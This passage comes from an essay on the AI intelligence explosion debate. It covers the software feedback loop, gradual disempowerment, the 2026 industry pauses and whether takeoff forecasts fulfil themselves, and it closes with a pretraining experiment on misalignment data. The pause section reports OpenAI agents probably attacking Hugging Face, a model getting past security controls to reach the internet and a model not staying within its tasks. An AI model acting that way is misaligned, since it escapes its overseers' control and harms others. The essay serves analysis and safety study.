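The result is sensitive to every step. In the second row, Davidson and Houlden double r because they count one doubling of training efficiency as worth two doublings in the number of AI researchers. They chose 2 as a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If they had used 1.7, the final estimate would have been almost exactly 1. They put the chance that progress will accelerate after automation at about 60 percent, but this figure comes largely from the range they chose, which simply runs from one-third of 1.2 to three times 1.2.

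*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reaches a similar position. The estimates it gives for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models fall on both sides of 1, and it describes the data on research inputs and outputs as very imperfect.

Davidson and Houlden expect a gentler acceleration than the simple equation gives. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the useful work done in a month, because they duplicate some of it and share the same chips. Their middle estimate is that doubling AI labour raises the pace of software progress by only about 23 percent. The threshold for acceleration is still r = 1, but with r = 1.2 each doubling of the software takes 0.97 times as long as the last. They also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the best that is physically possible. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth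 of the way there, and progress slows from then on.

But a fast takeoff doesn't depend entirely on r. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and estimate that this would make software progress about eight times faster from the start. Since they attribute half of recent AI progress to software, that pace would bring four years' worth of AI progress in one year even without further acceleration. They put the chance of more than three years' progress in one year at about 60 percent, and of more than ten years' at about 20 percent. These forecasts assume that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe.

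The most serious objection to the forecast is that AI researchers, however quickly they thought of ideas, would have to test them in experiments, and in a software explosion the number of chips is fixed. Let L be research labour and C the computing power for experiments, both starting at 1. Davidson and Houlden assume that total research input is √(L × C), so 900 times as much labour gives 30 times as much input. But labour may be a poorer substitute for chips. If the input is 2/(1/L + 1/C), adding labour alone less than doubles the input, however much is added. The software loop would then stall soon after automation.

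Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attempt to measure how well labour can replace experimental computing was inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs, which suggests that experiments are very important to its researchers. But researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a forecast published in 2025, thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow them down by only 40 percent. They were guessing, and the same shortage might hinder a vast number of fast machines far more than a few hundred people.

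### The evidence from 2026

Cunningham and his colleagues ask whether the software loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the research. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without additional researchers, chips or other outside inputs. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement", which writers use in incompatible ways. According to a note from METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities and employs two of the paper's authors, some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, others for growth faster than exponential, and others for improvement that needs no people.

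The calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples, so they set the return to research, which corresponds to r, at 1. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. To sustain the acceleration without outside help, those seven points would have to triple research effort again, or increase it by about 15 percent per point. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest an increase of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points would not quite double research effort, and the loop would have about 60 percent of the strength required to sustain the acceleration.

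The 9 percent figure depends on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, whereas Anthropic's 2026 system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model gives a figure of roughly 4. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms are becoming ten times as efficient each year, counting every stage of training. If that is right and effort grows at the same rate as before, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. If efficiency triples but research effort grows fivefold, the threshold would rise to about 23 percent.

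Effort is probably growing faster than before. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding by its own AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about 600 dollars in late August. He guesses that the sharpest rise came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. But these figures measure inputs, so they don't show how much faster the research went.

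Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar change in working methods. Its staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. According to an index Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, although the company used its own models to make the ratings. Yet its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. These findings are compatible, because if AI made a quarter of the work instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, research overall would go only a third faster.

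In a September 2026 post, the writer Ramez Naam asks where the intelligence explosion is and describes OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The results in Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards are mixed, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimization problem, but they fail most of the complicated debugging problems. A limited speed-up is therefore likely, because AI can take over the tasks it does well while people are still needed for the rest.

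Even a clear acceleration would be hard to interpret. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work than the last, as long as enough people and machines are added. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have been growing two- or threefold a year, so a faster pace could come from hiring. To detect the software loop, researchers would need to know how much progress AI adds when staff and chips stay the same, and the companies publish little of the necessary data. In METR's note, two researchers who co-wrote the paper say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

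### From one company to the economy

A self-sustaining software loop might still leave most of the economy untouched. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which help with other work. AI could become excellent at making algorithms more efficient, where a computer can quickly check the result, but improve much less at running a hospital. Reed (2026) likewise argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough to produce general superintelligence. Yudkowsky's forecast holds only if the abilities that improve algorithms are much the same as those that would let a machine defeat its opponents. If they are different, a software explosion could give one company much better training methods without giving it control of anything else.

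The loop could also stop early because AI helps with only part of the research. Suppose that training a model requires two processes of equal cost and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by slightly less than half, and improving the same process further saves almost nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the part that AI cannot improve holds it back.

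More money can relieve some bottlenecks. Better AI earns revenue and attracts investors, the money buys chips and data, and these produce better AI. In the most general version of Cunningham's model, the strengths of this economic loop and the software loop add together, so the two can sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* notes that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that rate it grows more than tenfold in two years, so studying only a fixed set of chips leaves out much of what is happening.

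This economic loop resembles Land's circuit of profit and machinery, and it is already running within the AI industry. Leading AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, though Cunningham and colleagues note that most of these companies' spending still comes from outside investment. That reliance on investment fits Land's point that expected future wealth can direct the present economy. But the loop has had little visible effect on the wider economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This evidence supports the claim that one industry is accelerating, which is much narrower than Land's claim about capital as a whole.

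Hanson's view gains some support from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models several research groups that learn from one another. It finds that the research community can sustain its own acceleration even when no single member could. Suppose each of three companies has a software loop with 0.6 of the strength it needs, and gains another 0.25 from each of its two rivals' discoveries. Each company would slow down on its own, but the combined strength is 1.1, so all three accelerate. The most advanced company would then have a reason to keep sharing, because its own progress would stop accelerating without the exchange. If a company's own loop passed 1, this reason would become much weaker, and the outcome would be more like the one Yudkowsky fears.

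### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any intelligence explosion. Of the work on AI safety, this paper comes closest to Land. They think economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does all this work more cheaply, these institutions can keep functioning while responding less and less to what people want.

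Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen. In the economy, people lose their jobs first and then their part in decisions. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, AI runs an efficient bureaucracy that no longer depends on democratic participation. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes reinforce one another, since wealth buys political influence and political decisions shape the economy. They expect the result to be a drift that nobody intends and that becomes practically impossible to reverse.

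Like Land, Kulveit and colleagues describe a system, driven by competition, that gradually stops needing humans. No machine has to rebel, and every firm that replaces its staff may be acting sensibly from its own point of view. Unlike him, they don't claim that capitalism is intelligent or has purposes of its own, and they regard the outcome as a catastrophe to prevent. Their argument is easier to defend than Land's because it requires only that institutions respond to whoever they depend on. It works even if r is well below 1, since machines need to become cheaper than people at most work but not better at improving themselves.

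States that live on oil offer a partial test. A government that gets most of its money from oil can neglect its citizens and still fund itself, and many have. Norway's has not, probably because the country was a stable democracy before it found oil. Institutions can therefore go on serving people for decades after the government's financial need for them has weakened. However, Norway still depends on Norwegians to run its economy and staff its government, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state that would not need its citizens for either.

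Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios of this kind treat technology as the main force in history and leave out how people respond. They include plenty of positive feedback but none that is negative. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without organised opposition or serious conflict. How people react will depend on how they interpret AI as well as on what it does, so public attitudes could change abruptly. He adopts the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people may decide not to go through.

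Jedlička is right that the forecast needs an account of resistance, and the same objection applies to Land, who mentions the "human security system" but expects it to lose. Yet resistance has usually worked because the people resisting were needed. A strike by dockers stops a port only if nobody else can unload the ships. If machines take over the work, a strike can't stop the port, and an army of machines would obey orders that conscripts might refuse. Kulveit and colleagues can accept that people will object and still predict that they will lose, if most of them object too late. The critics are right only if people start resisting while human labour is still valuable, when the losses are small and fall mainly on a few occupations.

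## Whether anyone can slow or steer the process

If resistance has to come early, it matters whether people can slow AI at all. Arguments about this often confuse three claims: that slowing AI is impossible, that it is possible but would do harm, and that it is possible and worth doing. Each claim needs its own evidence. A company that stops training models for a month disproves the strictest form of the first claim, but the pause may still do harm if a less careful rival overtakes the company.

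### Land and Mechanize on inevitability

Land makes the most radical case that no one can slow or steer the process, arguing that the time for decisions shrinks as events speed up. In his 2017 introduction, he adds that public discussion of acceleration starts "just in time to be too late". He likens the situation to a brake failure, and says that the colder accelerationists just laugh at anyone who finally wants to act.

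Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar observation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In Tolkien's story, however, Treebeard's people do act in time.

Land takes the speed of events as given, but a measure that slowed them would leave more time for the next decision. People can also decide in advance how to respond. American stock exchanges halt trading for fifteen minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7 percent, and nobody has to deliberate during the crash because regulators set the rule beforehand. Land's argument is strongest against institutions that wait for a crisis before considering what to do.

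Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of technology. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers can delay the water, but it will reach the valley floor. They argue that once an invention's prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes it. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, for example, independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Isolated societies also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, currency, tax officials and a standing army.

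Simultaneous invention shows that no single inventor is indispensable, so one company that gives up AI research will not stop it. It doesn't show what would happen if a law bound every company, since Hall and Héroult faced no such law. The comparison with Mexico is also consistent with a long delay. The Aztecs had no iron in 1519, some 2,700 years after it came into common use in the Near East, which is far longer than any delay proposed in the debate about AI.

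Barnett and his colleagues acknowledge that people have restrained some technologies, but they argue that nuclear power was easy to limit because coal and gas can also generate electricity, and that human cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage. They argue that restraint failed when a technology offered quick benefits that nothing else could provide. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within about five years. Barnett and his colleagues expect AI to follow this pattern because a country that refused it would quickly fall behind.

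They concede, however, that "delaying or regulating" such a technology may be possible. They are certain only about the eventual outcome, so their objection to slowing the technology has to rest on the separate claim that delay would do harm, because automation will bring great wealth and new cures. In *Water Above the Ocean*, keller, who largely accepts technological determinism, complains that this claim gets a paragraph and a half and no evidence. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If a few engineers can bring the date forward, other people can presumably delay it. Luke Drago concludes in *Technocalvinism* that people can still choose which technologies to develop first.

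### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had answered the argument from inevitability three years earlier in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She wrote that people worried about extinction had spent some fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence while dismissing slowing AI as too ambitious. She thought restraint was quite ordinary, and listed valuable technologies that people had held back for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human genetic modification. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human genetic modification, without requiring promises from one another, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

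In one of her examples, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows whether a vaccine would have worked, but the case is at least as good evidence that slowing a technology can do harm as that slowing one is possible.

Grace also doubts that economic forces are as strong as determinists suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She suspects that people who think about AI tend to treat any pressure, however weak, as irresistible and any temporary delay as worthless.

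Most of her examples fail Mechanize's test because they offered no quick and overwhelming advantage. Nuclear weapons did offer one, and both sides can cite them. Barnett and his colleagues point out that several countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Treaties, alliances and control of uranium and plutonium slowed the spread for decades without ending it. Advanced chips are a comparable bottleneck for AI, though anyone who steals a trained model can copy it in minutes, which no one can do with a bomb.

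### When rivals have a reason to race

Vinge had argued that competition would defeat any ban. Grace examined this with some simple games, which can be combined into one. Two rivals each choose whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a probability p that the AI destroys everything, which costs each side 10. The average result for one side is then:

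| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |
| Refrain | 0 | −10 |

If p is below 0.45, building is better whatever the rival does, and Vinge is right. If p is above 0.9, building is always worse. In between, each side does best by doing what the other does. With p at 0.5, as in Grace's example, a side that builds while its rival refrains gets −1 instead of 0, and a side that refrains while its rival builds gets −10 instead of −6. Each side would therefore prefer to stop if it were confident that the other had stopped too.

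Grace acknowledges that these numbers are invented. Extinction is surely worse than losing a contest, and if it counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold drops from 45 percent to about 8 percent. A race therefore depends heavily on what the rivals believe about the danger and whether they can check up on each other, and people can change both.

Slowing down could still backfire if only the most careful developers complied. Grace also lists the objection that delay now could make later progress more abrupt. If companies stopped training for a year while the world's stock of AI chips kept doubling every seven months, they would resume with more than three times as much computing power. A limit on chips would avoid that problem, but somebody would have to enforce it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning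 AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold the off switch, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### From the 2023 letter to the pauses of 2026

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk, who signed, launched his own AI company that July. The letter's failure shows that an appeal is not enough, but it is weak evidence of how companies would behave under an enforceable rule, because the letter gave no company any assurance that the others would stop.

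Anthropic had made its own promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped it in February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is good evidence for Vinge's view, because a company founded out of concern about AI's dangers had made its caution depend on what its rivals were doing.

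A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July 2026, but OpenAI slowed its training because of an accident. That month it found that its own agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month.

On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were the Hugging Face attack and AI systems' growing role in building their successors. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Of these proposals, Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators.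 Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this lets others watch what Anthropic does but slows nothing down. That is true, but in Grace's game, rivals who would prefer to stop need this kind of checking.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The endorsements committed them to very little. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit evaluators too, while Musk replied "Dario is right" but offered no policy (Outlook India, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

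OpenAI stopped work again later that month. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, it paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got past security controls and reached the internet. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors as a result. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests.

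These decisions count against the strictest form of Land's argument, since a company in the middle of a race decided within weeks and accepted the consequences, but they aren't evidence that an industry could do the same for years. Google did not wait. Freedom Bunker, which is not a strong source, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Shelving a release also slows AI less than it seems to, because the company can keep using the unreleased model for its own research.

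### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from extending the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay.

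Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. In October, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic had disclosed to investors a delay of more than a month, and it released new models on 9 November. But the piece accepts that the delay is probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

The length of the delay matters more than its sincerity. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which he also says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On these figures, a company that waited a year by itself would lose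 its lead over its American rivals, and if all the American companies waited a year, they would probably lose their lead over China. Six weeks is about as long as one company can wait without losing its lead, and a year is nearly nine times as long.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but says that slowing it is feasible and necessary. This position is coherent, but it leaves open how much slowing would be enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and leading its rivals to do the same.

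### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, though it may use the model for safety work in the meantime. He wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. He compares the rule to the control rods of a nuclear reactor.

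The comparison is apt because the rule sets a minimum time for each cycle of the feedback loop, which by Ord's argument rules out a mathematical singularity. With a 60-day wait, a company could complete at most six generations a year, however fast its machines ran, and with a 90-day wait at most four. The rule would slow faster loops proportionally more. A 60-day wait would add a sixth to a loop that takes a year, but would make a ten-day loop seven times as long.

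Such a limit would prevent a takeoff within days, but growth could still be very fast. If each generation doubled the rate of research, six generations would multiply it by 64. The company could also keep using its previous model during the wait. Unless an outsider checked, the company would have to judge for itself which research counted as safety work.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a different limit on the same day. They want to cap how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raise the cap as methods of control improve. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, they would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate it differently, and Altman and Brockman do not say who would punish a company that broke the limit.

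### Agreements between companies and between countries

Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might be breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. Amodei concludes that only legislation can bind everyone. His proposal is still an outline, and leaves a regulator to decide which models it would cover. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, rejects the call to slow down, and President Trump, who had already removed many of the existing rules, is sceptical.

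The agreements governments reached in 2026 do not limit the speed of AI development. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. A company could comply with all of it and train its models as fast as before. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The channel makes it less likely that either side will mistake an accident for an attack, but neither has promised to develop AI more slowly.

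Amodei's model for a treaty is SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. They set up a hotline in June 1963 but signed the first SALT agreements only in 1972, which fits Land's view that institutions are too slow. However, they signed a ban on most nuclear tests in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis frightened both of them. That treaty covered tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. A training run inside a data centre is more like an underground test, since checking it would probably require inspections too.

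## Whether predicting takeoff helps to bring it about

Anyone who wants to slow AI down has to consider whether earlier warnings about it helped speed it up. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted event happen sooner or makes it more likely. The CCRU thought hyperstitions worked this way. A forecast can also defeat itself, as when a warning about an epidemic persuades people to stay at home. Forecasts of takeoff could fulfil themselves by attracting founders and investors, by convincing rivals that they are in a race, or by entering the training text from which AI models learn how an AI behaves.

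When a forecast helps to bring about the event it predicts, the fact that it came true is poor evidence that the event was bound to happen. Suppose the chance of human-level AI by some date is 20 percent if nobody expects it, and rises by half a percentage point for every point of probability that investors assign to it. If investors believe the chance is 20 percent, their investment raises it to 30 percent. If they then believe 30, it rises to 35, and the two figures eventually converge on 40. A forecaster who said 40 percent from the start would be right, but half of that figure would come from investors' belief.

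### Founders and money

DeepMind's first investment came through people who were forecasting superintelligence. Yudkowsky's institute held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with money from Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis met Thiel there, according to LittleSis. Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the August 2010 summit in San Francisco. According to a review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel.

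Hassabis had prepared for the meeting for a year. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, according to Business Insider, which cites a *New York Times* report. Thiel agreed to meet Hassabis and his co-founders, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day, and later invested about 2.25 million dollars. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also worried about superintelligence, invested only in later rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company, according to a correction to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

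Hassabis planned so carefully that he might well have reached Thiel without the summit. But few investors in 2010 would have listened to a company whose goal was general intelligence, and the summit brought together people who would. Legg, Hassabis's co-founder, has also said that Kurzweil's forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) helped convince him that human-level AI would arrive within decades.

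Worry about superintelligence played a larger part in the founding of OpenAI. In 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman praised the book on his blog in February 2015. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) opens with an argument about AI at Musk's birthday party that July between Musk and Larry Page, the chief executive of Google, which by then owned DeepMind. Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future machines. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) also points to conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress.

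In a May 2015 email to Musk, which became public through their later lawsuit, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with several others that December. Fear of AI alone might have led them to oppose it, but they also believed it was coming anyway, which gave them a reason to build it.

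On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else". He added in the same post, which the newsletter Smoking Robot reproduces, that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a motive to tease him, because Yudkowsky had publicly criticised him two months earlier. But the claim about DeepMind has independent support, and Altman was in a position to know why he started OpenAI. The claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else is much harder to defend.

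### What cheaper computing and demand explain

Several of the main advances in AI owed little to forecasts of takeoff. The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition relied on video-game chips, and in 2017 a Google group working mainly on translation published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google had a large AI group before it bought DeepMind, and it could use better AI in search, advertising and translation whether or not anyone expected a singularity.

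Musk tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, according to another *Book review* of Mallaby's book. Google reportedly paid about 650 million dollars, nearly 300 times what Thiel had invested. Forecasts of superintelligence therefore had the most influence when a small amount of money could keep a company going. Once the technology worked, ordinary commercial demand could supply far more money.

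The forecasts still had some effect alongside these other causes. Google invented the transformer, but OpenAI built the GPT models with it and released ChatGPT, which made competitors hurry. If worried founders had not started OpenAI, a similar product would probably have come later, perhaps by a year or two, though nobody can measure the delay. Such a delay would be a small change in the history of computing, but it could matter a great deal to someone who thinks that the problem of controlling AI must be solved before takeoff.

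### Forecasts and races

Hassabis now describes his industry in language that would have suited the summit where he looked for funding. In June 2026 the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quoted him as saying that people would one day realise they had been standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He also feared a race to the bottom among the leading AI companies.

Critics accuse two recent forecasts of encouraging such a race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling superhuman AI at OpenAI, published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, that automated researchers would then quickly develop superintelligence, and that the United States had to get there before China. He also started an investment fund based on this outlook, which managed more than $1.5 billion by mid-2025, according to *The Wall Street Journal*.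 Gideon Futerman replied on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2024 that presenting AI as a national-security emergency makes cooperation harder and would encourage the contest Aschenbrenner describes.

Aschenbrenner had already answered much of this. He argued that governments would notice the importance of AI once its abilities became obvious, no matter who wrote about it. He also argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on safety, and could offer its rivals a deal from a position of strength. This is close to Altman's reasoning in 2015 and has the same weakness: it may be sound advice for each side if the other will race regardless, but when both sides follow it, they cause the race they each expected.

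It is hard to tell how much effect Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay had. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. But the US government had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, so rivalry with China was already shaping policy before the essay appeared.

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario in which an American company and a Chinese one race to automate AI research and American leaders are afraid to slow down. In one ending they carry on and the AI kills almost everyone, while in the other they slow down in time to regain control. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the industry, objected that such material works as marketing for companies that raise money by saying AGI is near.

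Kokotajlo and his co-authors replied to such concerns in the scenario itself, writing that they meant it as a prediction, not a recommendation, and inviting readers to write alternatives. But they could not control what readers took from it. Vice President Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it, and when an interviewer asked about a pause, he wondered whether China would pause too. In Paris that February, he had already dismissed worries about AI safety, so the scenario had not given him this view, but it evidently had not changed his mind either.

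The game based on Grace's examples shows why one forecast can have opposite effects. Let p again be the chance of disaster if anyone builds, and let r be the chance that the rival builds. With the same gains and losses as before, building is the better choice if

r > 2 − 0.9/p

If p is 0.5, building is better when r is above 20 percent. If p is 0.8, r has to be above 87.5 percent. A government that puts p at 0.5 and r at 10 percent should therefore hold back. A forecast that raised its estimate of r to 50 percent would make it build, unless the forecast also raised its estimate of p to 0.8. Aschenbrenner thought the control problem was solvable, so his essay mainly gives readers reasons to raise r. "AI 2027" gives them reasons to raise both p and r.

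Fisher and Severini make a more general criticism of claims that transformative AI is inevitable. (This Fisher is a political scientist at Georgetown University, not the British critic of capitalism.) They argue that the dispute depends more on assumptions about history than on technical knowledge. Someone who is certain that AGI is coming has to be certain that intelligence need not be biological, that the long-run pattern of history will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially, and nobody can be sure of all three. They cite a 2020 economics paper that estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so past growth may have depended on hiring ever more researchers.

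People may also mistake the influence of earlier forecasts for independent evidence. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts. But about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had organised, and people who attend a conference on AGI are likely to take it seriously already. Some of them had probably got their expectations from Vinge or Kurzweil.

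Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Altman's 2015 email is good evidence that this mechanism exists, but it doesn't show that belief matters more than profit or computing power. Sceptics' long-range forecasts can fail too. Theodore Modis, who expects growth to follow S-curves, predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72 percent, but it has since reached about 92 percent in the United States.

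They hope that more doubt would give governments and companies room to choose, but it matters what people doubt. Someone who doubts that superhuman AI is possible has no reason to prepare for it. People who think it is possible and dangerous have a reason to negotiate if they doubt that rivals will build it regardless. Grace, for example, takes the danger seriously and argues for slowing AI down.

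### Forecasts as training text

The third route is through the text used to train AI, and it does not depend on persuading anyone. A language model first learns to predict a huge quantity of text, which is called pretraining. Its developers then train it further to behave like a helpful assistant, which is called post-training. In the March 2025 post *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), warned that a model might learn from texts about dangerous AI that it is supposed to be dangerous. Later that year, he still called the effect "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

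Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable internal settings), on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text. The first version used ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI by replacing about 9 percent of the pretraining documents. For the other two, they added artificial documents, such as news articles and stories, which made up about 1 percent of the text. AI systems behaved badly in the documents added for one version and well in those added for the other.

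They then gave each model short scenarios and asked it to choose between a good action and a bad one. One question, based on "AI 2027", asks whether an AI designing its successor would make it loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to itself. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back another 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, to test whether any effect spread to situations the documents had not covered.

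| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, questions covered by the documents | Bad choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

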